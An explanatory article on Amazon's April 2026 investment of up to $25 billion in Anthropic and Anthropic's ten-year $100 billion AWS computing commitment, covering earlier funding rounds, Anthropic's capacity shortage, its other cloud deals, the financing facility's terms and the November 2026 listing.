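# Amazon's investment of up to $25 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic's $100 billion AWS commitment (April 2026)

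## The two companies and their dealings before April 2026

On April 20, 2026, Amazon announced that it was investing $5 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and would invest up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. On the same day, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents out computing power and software, and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. The companies described the link between the investment and the spending differently. Amazon described the spending first and then introduced the investment with the word "Separately", while Anthropic listed the investment as one of three parts of a single agreement. Reuters also treated the two as one transaction, under a headline that made the investment part of the cloud deal (Kachwala, 2026, *Amazon to invest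 up to $25 billion in Anthropic*).

### Anthropic and Amazon

Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. The company's legal name is Anthropic, PBC, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before it went public. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

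Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text, such as answers, summaries and computer code, from an enormous body of existing text. Large models on which other companies can build applications are also called "foundation models". Anthropic offers Claude to the public as a chatbot and to companies as a component for their own software. In March 2024 most of Anthropic's customers were businesses, including the search engine DuckDuckGo and the travel publisher Lonely Planet, according to *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (Day and Metz, 2024).

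In its April 2026 announcement, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at more than $30 billion, up from approximately $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $2.5 billion in one month has a run rate of $30 billion. Because Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in under four months, it was far higher than the company's actual revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic did not state which period it had scaled up. Amazon also reports run rates for parts of its business. With its first-quarter results for 2026, it said its chip business had passed a run rate of $20 billion, and it raised the figure to $25 billion a quarter later.

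Anthropic was a two-year-old startup when Amazon first invested in it, and it was still privately held when it signed the April deal. It went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

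Amazon is best known for its online store, but it also sells advertising, subscriptions and electronic devices, and runs physical shops. It reports its results in three segments: North America, International and AWS. AWS began in 2006 and rents computing, storage, databases and other services to customers, who use them instead of running their own data centers. According to its annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026), Amazon books most AWS revenue when customers use a service, based on how much they use, while some services are sold as a fixed quantity over a fixed term.

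AWS also runs Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers customers AI models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Amazon therefore invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude.

### Why an AI developer rents computing power

A large language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to text. Training sets these parameters. A large group of connected chips runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word or word fragment with what follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The chips repeat this across all the training text. Further rounds of training then shape the model into a useful assistant.

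Inference means running the finished model on chips to respond to each request, without changing the model's parameters. A company pays for training in large sums before the new model has earned anything, while inference costs rise with every request. If there is too little capacity for inference at busy times, the service slows down or fails.

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor, such as Amazon's Graviton, can run almost any program but performs relatively few of these operations at once. An AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to perform thousands at once, and it needs fast memory close by to keep it supplied with data. Nvidia makes the best-known AI chips. Amazon's own line is Trainium, which SiliconANGLE (2023) described as specialized for training models with more than 100 billion parameters. When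 Amazon first invested in Anthropic, it offered Trainium for training and a second line, Inferentia, for inference. By April 2026, however, Amazon was running most of Bedrock's inference on Trainium, and neither company mentioned Inferentia in its announcement of the new deal.

In principle, Anthropic could buy such chips and put them in its own buildings. Amazon's accounts give an idea of what this involves. At the end of 2025, Amazon had property and equipment worth $357 billion on its books, including warehouses. In April 2026 it expected capital expenditure of around $200 billion for the year, largely for AI development, as Kachwala reported. Amazon depreciates its servers over five to six years, and at the start of 2025 it cut the estimate for some of them from six years to five because of the pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Its electricity contracts, though, can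 run for 20 years. A data center's owner takes on these costs before any customer pays.

An AI developer that rents computing capacity leaves construction and much of the up-front financing to the cloud company. But it pays that company's margin and depends on its construction schedule and, in Amazon's case, partly on its chips. *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article on Amazon's second investment in Anthropic by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gave cost as the main reason startups seek such partnerships. A developer that rents still bears part of the risk of overbuilding if it promises to spend a minimum amount over ten years.

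Companies measure computing capacity on this scale in gigawatts. Trainium2, Trainium3 and Nvidia chips differ in performance, so a chip count is a poor measure of a mixed fleet's capacity. All of them use electrical power, and a data center can run only as many chips as its power supply and cooling allow. One gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Gigawatts are a weak measure of computing because they describe the power going into a data center, and newer chips generally do more calculations with the same electricity. The 5 gigawatts in the April deal include generations of Trainium that do not exist yet, so nobody can convert the figure into an amount of computation. The unit does allow rough comparisons between customers. In its first-quarter results, Amazon listed Anthropic's "up to" 5 gigawatts alongside a commitment from OpenAI to use approximately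 2.

### The first $8 billion, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic became an AWS customer in 2021, two years before Amazon invested in it. Google was the first of Anthropic's investors to become a large cloud partner. Early in 2023, Google invested $300 million for a reported 10% stake and became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", but Amazon overtook it a few months later (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*). Claude became available on Amazon Bedrock in April 2023.

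On September 25, 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. It paid $1.25 billion immediately and, according to Day and Metz, had the option to invest the rest before the end of March 2024. Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion on March 27, 2024.

In return for Amazon's investment, Anthropic made several commitments, most of them in the first round. Under the terms Amazon published in September 2023, AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models, and Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads there. Anthropic would build, train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia and help develop later generations of both chips. It also made a long-term commitment to offer future models through Bedrock, where AWS customers would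 get early access to certain features for customizing them. Amazon's developers also gained access to Claude.

The two companies described the chip arrangement differently. Amazon's version reads as though future Claude models would run only on Amazon's hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* describes the Amazon chips as coming "in addition to existing solutions". Anthropic's version fits the later facts better, since Day and Metz noted at the time of the second payment in March 2024 that Anthropic had also committed to using Google's chips.

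The 2026 wording also uses "separately" for the investment, unlike the wording of 2023. Amazon then listed its investment among the terms of the collaboration, in the same bullet list as the cloud and chip commitments, and in March 2024 it still called the investment "one part" of the broader arrangement.

The second $4 billion followed on November 22, 2024, when the Associated Press published *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic*. This time Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic had already promised to use Trainium, but the engineering work now went deeper. It said its engineers were working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, writing kernels (small programs that control the chip's calculations directly) and contributing to Neuron, the software developers need to use Trainium. The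 work was useful to Amazon beyond the revenue, because a new chip is hard to sell without mature software. AWS customers got a period of early access to fine-tuning new Claude models on their own data, which Amazon presented as a benefit exclusive to them.

Amazon took another year to pay the full $8 billion investment reported in headlines in November 2024. By the end of 2024 it had invested $5.3 billion, which means it had paid only about $1.3 billion of the second $4 billion. It paid the rest in two installments in 2025, and Amazon (2026) confirmed a total of $8.0 billion in its quarterly report for early 2026.

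| When Amazon paid | Amount ($ billion) | Total to date ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| March 2024 | 2.75 | 4.0 |
| By the end of 2024 | about 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

All of this money took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares in the borrowing company, typically when it next raises money or goes public. The investor pays now and the share price is set later, which is useful when a young company is hard to value. Until the note converts, its holder is a creditor and would normally have a claim ahead of the shareholders if the company failed.

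Amazon's notes convert into nonvoting preferred stock. Preferred stock has priority over common stock in a payout, such as when the company is sold or closes down. The shares carry no ordinary votes, so Amazon could own a growing part of Anthropic without gaining a say in the election of its directors. The first portion converted in the first quarter of 2025. Until then, Amazon held only loans for this money, although the 2023 announcement had referred to a "minority ownership position." More notes converted in the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but some were still outstanding when the companies signed the April deal.

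Anthropic did not tie itself to Amazon alone in any of these rounds. Google invested a further $2 billion in late 2023, and DeepLearning.AI's article says Anthropic used Google's cloud in return. "Primary" has meant first among several suppliers throughout. In April 2026, Anthropic kept AWS as its primary training and cloud provider while also describing workloads "spread across a range of chips". Neither company's announcements in 2023 and 2024 put a dollar figure on what Anthropic would spend at AWS. The April deal set that figure at $100 billion over ten years, an average of $10 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025.

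## Why Anthropic was short of computing power

### How fast demand grew

Anthropic presented the April deal as a way to catch up with demand for Claude. According to company statements listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, its run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion by February 12, 2026 and more than $30 billion by April 6. On May 28, when it announced a $65 billion fundraising round, Anthropic (2026) said the run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month.

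Growth was slower after May. The latest run-rate revenue figure is about $81 billion on October 31, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) took from a securities filing. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing also contained a warning that growth might slow sharply.

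Anthropic's actual revenue also rose steeply in 2026, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*) to $11.6 billion in the second (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $17.0 billion in the third (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

OpenAI has disputed the level of these figures, as Nusca (2026) reported on April 14 in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*. Part of the dispute was about gross recognition, which means recording the full price a customer pays as revenue even when a partner, such as a cloud company, makes the sale and keeps a share. The newsletter savvymonk judged both companies' accounting defensible. A different method would lower Anthropic's figures, but it could not account for their tripling in one quarter.

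### Why capacity lagged behind

Most of Anthropic's customers can use Claude more without signing a new contract. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. The S-1 is the prospectus that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26. A company with an account can double its use in a week by giving Claude to more of its staff, or by moving them from the chatbot to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code is an agent that reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again, so one instruction can set off many requests to the model.

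Capacity grows much more slowly. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said building out a data center takes a year or two. Anthropic's own contracts have similar delays. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025, but its minimum spending period there began only in November 2026. It announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom in April 2026, and the first of that capacity will arrive in 2027. Suppliers can also be late. In October, Microsoft told investors that some of the AI chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule, as Sean reported.

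The chips that ran Claude in early 2026 therefore depended largely on decisions from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said revenue had grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $16 billion by the end of March, but it passed $30 billion a few days later. Revenue would grow almost a hundredfold in a year at that speed.

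### What users noticed

In its announcement of the Amazon deal, Anthropic acknowledged that growth was straining its infrastructure. In particular, it said "unprecedented consumer growth" had affected reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. Pro and Max are paid plans for individuals, and Team is a plan for groups of colleagues. Anthropic did not mention its Enterprise plan or the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The omission is consistent with Anthropic having protected its largest customers first, although the company did not say it had done so.

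Claude Code has a cap on how much each subscriber can do in a five-hour window, and until May 6 Anthropic lowered the cap for Pro and Max accounts at peak hours. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that Anthropic had to ration access during this period. Anthropic also changed its enterprise pricing to charge the heaviest users more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Axios also reported that some consumers were getting worse results from Claude and blamed a lack of computing power.

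OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, went further in an April memo. According to savvymonk, she wrote that Anthropic's customers were experiencing throttling (deliberate slowing or capping of use), weaker availability and less reliable uptime. Dresser works for a competitor, but Anthropic's own admission a few days later supports her general point. The admission included no outage dates or uptime percentages, so the severity is hard to judge. It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from a shortage of chips and how much from software faults.

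The shortage also depended on how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and research. Kahn estimated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. These figures are hard to reconcile with *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which put all computing and infrastructure costs lower, at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. By either estimate, serving customers took less than 30% of the computing budget. Anthropic could have eased the limits by giving more of its capacity to customers, but that would have slowed work on its next models.

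### Whether it was a planning error

In early April, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" ("compute" means computing power). Kim reported its figures in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI said its own capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and that it was planning for 30 by 2030. It estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It concluded that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve". In her memo, Dresser called Anthropic's failure to buy enough capacity a "strategic misstep", a phrase that GeekWire contrasted with the Amazon deal a week later.

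OpenAI's estimates of Anthropic's capacity look reasonable, although OpenAI had an interest in the comparison because both companies were preparing to go public (Quartz, 2026). Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $9.9 billion, an annual pace of about $39 billion. At Amodei's prices, that would pay for 2.6 to 3.9 gigawatts, close to what OpenAI had predicted for the end of the year.

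However, OpenAI had only about a third more computing capacity than Anthropic in 2025, by OpenAI's own count. The large gap was in their plans for later years. Anthropic's shortage in early 2026 therefore had more to do with how fast it was growing than with how much capacity OpenAI had.

Amodei had defended Anthropic's caution two months before the memos. He told Patel that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that believed this could order $1 trillion of computing a year, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached $800 billion instead, the lab would go bankrupt. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. Amodei was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it. He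 called the choice a "hellish demand prediction problem". He also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without working out the risk (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose a lab must buy next year's computing capacity now, can neither cancel nor resell it, and has no other costs. It uses half for training and half for inference, and each dollar of inference capacity supports three dollars of revenue, the ratio in Amodei's simplified model. Each dollar of total capacity then supports $1.50 of revenue. A cautious lab buys $40 billion of capacity and can serve $60 billion of demand, while a bold lab buys $80 billion and can serve $120 billion.

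| Demand next year | Cautious lab | Bold lab |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Loses $10 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| $60 billion | Earns $20 billion | Loses $20 billion |
| $120 billion | Earns $20 billion, turns away $60 billion of business | Earns $40 billion |

The bold lab does $20 billion better in a boom and $40 billion worse otherwise, so on average it does better only if the chance of a boom is above two in three. A multi-year contract makes this worse because the loss recurs every year until demand catches up.

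The example leaves out customers who go to a competitor and stay there, the loss that matters most to OpenAI's argument. If turning away $60 billion of business also cost the cautious lab $20 billion in later profit, the bold lab would need only an even chance of a boom.

The risk of bankruptcy, which Amodei cites, is a good reason not to order $1 trillion of computing a year, but it does not settle whether Anthropic should have bought somewhat more than it did. In the example, a cautious lab that bought $48 billion of capacity instead of $40 billion would lose only $8 billion more in a bad year.

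Amodei expected AI at the level of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel also argued that a company that believed this should want all the capacity it could get, especially if a competitor was buying it. He thought Anthropic was buying as if it expected the same results in ten years. Amodei answered that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in research, and that Anthropic was already buying about as much as the biggest companies. He conceded that its capacity "won't capture the full 10x a year".

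That concession is the best evidence on the planning question. Anthropic knowingly bought less computing power than its past growth rate would have required, accepting the risk of a shortage, and a shortage followed when demand grew faster than that rate. "Misstep" is a fair word for the result, but to avoid it, Anthropic would have had to bet in 2025 on growth that even its optimistic chief executive did not plan for. Buying more was also risky. According to Kahn, in June 2026 customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business with Anthropic, a small fraction of what it had promised its suppliers, and many customers could cut their use with little or no notice.

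### The other capacity deals

Amazon was one of several suppliers that Anthropic turned to. The table combines Anthropic's announcements with the S-1 contract terms that Sean and Zinner reported. The minimum amounts come from the S-1 version that Anthropic filed on November 2, 2026.

| Supplier | Size | Start | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity announced in November 2025; minimum now $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | November 2026 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or block by block for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
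| Google, with Broadcom | 5 gigawatts announced in April 2026; minimum of $121.3 billion to Google, to July 2033 | April 2026 for the Google contract, 2027 for the 5 gigawatts | Google contract: after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts; minimum of $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | May 2026 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| SpaceX | More than 0.3 gigawatts at first; up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | May 2026 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

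The sizes are not directly comparable because gigawatts measure the capacity a supplier will provide, while the dollar minimums measure what Anthropic must pay. The minimums can also change quickly. The Google figure was about $114.5 billion in the first public version of the S-1, a week earlier. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031, though that estimate depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

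Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are its least flexible. If it spends less than the minimum, it must generally pay the difference, and low demand does not entitle it to end the contracts. The labs in the example likewise had to pay for their capacity whether or not customers came.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs an AI business and its data centers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion, or $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice. The companies made further agreements until October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

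A short notice period makes the extra purchase in the example much less risky. Suppose the bold lab could cancel its second $40 billion of capacity on 90 days' notice, and gave notice as soon as it saw that demand was weak. It would lose about $10 billion on that capacity instead of $40 billion, and the extra purchase would pay off on average if the chance of a boom were above one in three. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and it might want the chips back for its competing model, Grok.

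Anthropic also has smaller and later sources of supply, none of which could help users in the spring of 2026. It has announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus that the data center company TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

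### What changed after April

The first clear improvement came on May 6, sixteen days after the Amazon announcement. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max and Team subscribers and for Enterprise customers who pay per seat. It stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for Pro and Max accounts, and it raised the API limits for its Opus models considerably. All three changes took effect that day.

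Anthropic announced higher usage limits together with the SpaceX deal, which gave it the whole of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX could deliver quickly because the building already existed and was available. Morningstar reported that Musk said his company had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic also had software for dividing its work among different makes of chip, which Forlini described as the product of years of investment. This presumably helped it put many Nvidia chips to use at short notice.

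The SpaceX deal is therefore probably the main reason for the higher limits, although other deals probably contributed. Anthropic raised the limits immediately, even though it expected the Memphis capacity "within the month", and it also credited its other recent deals. Amazon is the most likely other contributor, since it had promised significant new Trainium2 capacity for the second quarter. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic said how much of that capacity had arrived by May 6. Amazon's share should be larger by the end of the year, when nearly 1 gigawatt of its new capacity is due, about three times the initial amount from SpaceX.

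Reliability is harder to assess, because higher limits add load by letting each subscriber use more, and Anthropic published no uptime or speed figures alongside them. The strongest sign that the strain eased is that Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction, since it had said its service suffered most during those hours.

Anthropic's accounts provide a less direct measure of the shortage. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned about $1.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. This rose to about $2.10 in the second quarter, as revenue grew faster than capacity, and fell to about $1.70 in the third, when computing costs rose by 77% and revenue by 47%. Price changes and more efficient models also affect the ratio, but the pattern fits a shortage that was worst in the spring and eased over the summer.

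It also matches what Amodei told Patel in February. He said a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers use chips it had meant for research, and a loss when it overestimates demand. Anthropic had forecast an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, according to The Next Web. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, with more capacity to pay for and slower growth.

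## How Amazon's money is paid in

In April, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. It did not disclose the share price for the first payment or what it would receive for the rest, and it did not explain the "commercial milestones" tied to the later money. Ten days later, Amazon disclosed some of these details in its 10-Q, the quarterly report that a listed US company files with the securities regulator. More details appeared in its next 10-Q, on July 31, and in Anthropic's prospectus in the autumn.

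### The first $5 billion

In April, Amazon paid $5 billion for nonvoting preferred stock. Buying stock directly fixed the price immediately, unlike the convertible notes of the earlier rounds, so Amazon knew how much of Anthropic it was getting. Neither the announcement nor the first 10-Q gave that price.

Amazon's second-quarter 10-Q lists the shares as Series G preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Private companies sell preferred stock in lettered rounds, and investors putting cash into the same round normally pay the same price, so the name is a good clue to what Amazon paid. Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G round in February, at a valuation of $380 billion including the new money, according to AllMind.

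Amazon's accounts also suggest that its April purchase was priced at a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. On March 31, Amazon valued the Anthropic preferred stock it already held at about $32.0 billion, after marking it up that quarter to reflect new share prices. The April purchase brought this to $37.0 billion. AllMind lists a further markup of $50.5 billion in the second quarter, when Anthropic sold its Series H shares, which implies that the stock had risen to about 2.36 times its earlier value. Series H valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the $65 billion it raised, which is 2.37 times $380 billion and almost exactly the same increase. If Amazon had paid close to the Series H price in April, the older $32.0 billion of stock would have had to rise to 2.58 times its value to produce the same markup.

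The shares Amazon bought for $5 billion at the February price were worth about $11.8 billion by May 28 ($5 billion × 900 ÷ 380). This estimate ignores the shares Anthropic issued between the two rounds, including those it sold to Amazon, but the close match in Amazon's accounts suggests that they made little difference.

Amazon therefore seems to have bought at a two-month-old price, although Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since then. The April announcements do not explain why Anthropic accepted that price. Anthropic was short of computing power and the deal provided as much as 5 gigawatts, which may have been reason enough.

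### The $20 billion financing facility

The later $20 billion comes through a financing facility, an agreement that lets Anthropic draw cash from Amazon. None of it was available when the companies signed. According to Amazon's first-quarter 10-Q, parts of it become available as Amazon reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Anthropic then decides whether to draw them. If it does, Amazon receives new convertible notes or, once Anthropic has gone public, common stock. The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", such as a stock market listing.

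Amazon, not Anthropic, must therefore meet the milestones. Amazon's announcement suggested otherwise, because commercial milestones in an investment usually measure the progress of the company receiving the money, such as its revenue or orders. Cape Fear Advisors also read the 10-Q to mean that the facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. On this reading, selling more Claude would not give Anthropic access to the money, and weak sales alone would not end that access.

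The arrangement suits a company that rents computing power. Anthropic's bills rise when new capacity arrives, which may be months before enough customers are using it to cover the cost. Because the facility grows as Amazon delivers capacity, Anthropic can get cash at about the time it needs it. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic waits for both the computing power and the money.

Amazon's description does not specify how much capacity each milestone requires, how much money each one releases, or what happens if Amazon misses one. It also omits the price at which new notes would convert into shares. The terms of Amazon's older notes were no clearer, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in June.

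Amazon also does not define delivery. Data center contracts commonly count capacity as delivered once it has power, has passed agreed tests and is ready for the customer to use. Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic also contains obligations about the performance of Amazon's chips, so the tests could cover speed as well as the amount of capacity, but this is a guess because Amazon does not connect those obligations to the facility.

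If Amazon released the $20 billion evenly across 5 gigawatts, Anthropic would have access to $4 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, so just under $4 billion would be available by then. The real schedule could make much more or much less available at the start.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, made a few weeks earlier, works quite differently. Amazon set out the terms of both in the same 10-Q.

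| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Possible later payments | Up to $20 billion | $35 billion |
| What triggers them | Amazon delivers computing capacity and Anthropic asks for the money | OpenAI meets milestones or goes public, whichever comes first; Amazon can also choose to pay sooner |
| What Amazon receives | Convertible notes, or common stock after a listing | Preferred stock, or in some cases common stock after a listing |
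| Price of the later shares | Not given | Same as for the first $15 billion |
| End date | 30 months after a listing | December 31, 2028, or earlier in some circumstances |

OpenAI's listing would require Amazon to pay the rest of the $35 billion, subject to conditions. Anthropic's listing changed what Amazon would receive for future payments and started the 30-month countdown, but it triggered no payment under the terms Amazon described.

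Amazon can choose to buy its remaining OpenAI shares early at a fixed price, which benefits Amazon if OpenAI's value rises. Under the Anthropic facility, Anthropic has the choice instead and can decline to draw the money if it finds cheaper funding elsewhere.

### The second $5 billion

Amazon made its next payment through Anthropic's Series H round, announced on May 28, buying $5 billion of the new preferred stock. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts the total for the quarter at $10 billion, which matches the two $5 billion purchases that EconoTimes lists. With the $8 billion of older notes, Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 30. EconoTimes and AllMind report from the second-quarter 10-Q that $15 billion of the facility remained.

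This payment almost certainly did not depend on a milestone. The April deal also gave Amazon an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future fundraising rounds, and any amount it invested this way would reduce the $20 billion facility. The Series H purchase fits that option because it was for the full $5 billion and reduced the facility by the same amount. Amazon also received preferred stock, whereas a draw on the facility would have given it notes because Anthropic was still private.

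The option also means that the second payment was part of the $25 billion announced in April. The Series H total of $65 billion included $15 billion that investors had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon, so adding Amazon's Series H purchase to the April figure would count the same money twice.

Amazon paid far more per share this time. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a Series H price of $589.01. At that price, $5 billion buys about 8.5 million shares, compared with about 20 million at the February price. In return, Amazon got a definite holding, whereas if it had left the $5 billion in the facility, Anthropic would have decided when or whether to take the money.

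The remaining $15 billion is an upper limit. Anthropic can draw only the part that Amazon's deliveries have made available, and neither EconoTimes nor AllMind reports how much that was on June 30.

The figures of $18 billion paid and $15 billion remaining are firm for June 30 but only probable for the autumn. Amazon's (2026) main financial highlights for the third quarter, published on October 29, mention no new payment to Anthropic, but they might not include a draw of a few billion dollars. EconoTimes was still using the June 30 figures on October 26, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public.

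### What the listing changed

Before the listing, Amazon held preferred stock and convertible notes. Afterwards, its shares were Class N stock, a kind of common stock that Anthropic created mainly for its strategic business partners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class N the same economic rights as Class A, the shares sold to the public, but generally no voting rights.

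Amazon lost its priority in a payout when it exchanged its preferred stock for common stock. That priority matters mainly when a company is worth less than its investors put in. Amazon had paid $18 billion for its share of a company worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so it gave up very little.

In return, Amazon gained an easier way to sell its shares. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but they generally become Class A voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Ordinary investors who buy from Amazon therefore receive the same voting shares as everyone else on the Nasdaq.

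The notes are harder to trace, but the size of Amazon's holding shows that many of them must have become shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives each company's projected share of Anthropic's stock after the offering, using figures from an amended prospectus. Amazon's preferred stock alone could not have amounted to 14.7%. At the Series H price it was worth about $92.5 billion, or 9.6% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, and the new shares Anthropic sold at the listing would have reduced this to about 9%.

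The other 5 to 6 percentage points must have come largely from the notes that were still outstanding in the spring. This estimate is rough because a private company's valuation usually counts shares promised to employees, while the 14.7% covers only stock that Anthropic has issued, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap. EconoTimes gives one figure for Amazon's whole holding, so a small part of the notes may still be unconverted.

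The unused facility remained in place after the listing, but any further draws would now give Amazon common stock, presumably Class N. The facility should expire around May 19, 2029. If Anthropic drew all $15 billion at the offer price of $83, it would issue about 181 million shares, or 1% of the company. At the February valuation, the same sum would have bought nearly 4%. Amazon has not said how it and Anthropic would set the price, so a discount to the market price is possible.

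Anthropic also needs the money less than it did in April. Its public offering raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company, since existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares in the planned offering. The $15 billion facility would add less than a fifth to that. It would cover about four and a half months of computing at the third-quarter rate, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion.

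### The private placement

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of stock to chosen investors in a private placement. Google was the largest buyer that EconoTimes identified. A March 2026 agreement allowed it to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the offering price. That would be 135,135,135 shares at the $74 price assumed in the amended prospectus, or about 120 million at the final price of $83.

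Google's agreement, like Amazon's, has a financing facility, and buying shares reduces the amount left in it. Google's agreement also limits its ownership. If the full purchase would take Google above that limit, Google buys fewer shares and puts the rest of the money into a note.

That leaves about $16 billion from other buyers, and EconoTimes does not say whether Amazon was one of them. The money probably did not come from the $15 billion left in Amazon's facility, though the sums are close. Amazon had already used its $5 billion option in full. To draw the other $15 billion, its deliveries would have had to open the entire facility within seven months, when Anthropic expected less than a fifth of the 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Amazon could still have bought shares under a new agreement, so it had paid at least $18 billion by the listing.

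### How much of Anthropic Amazon owns

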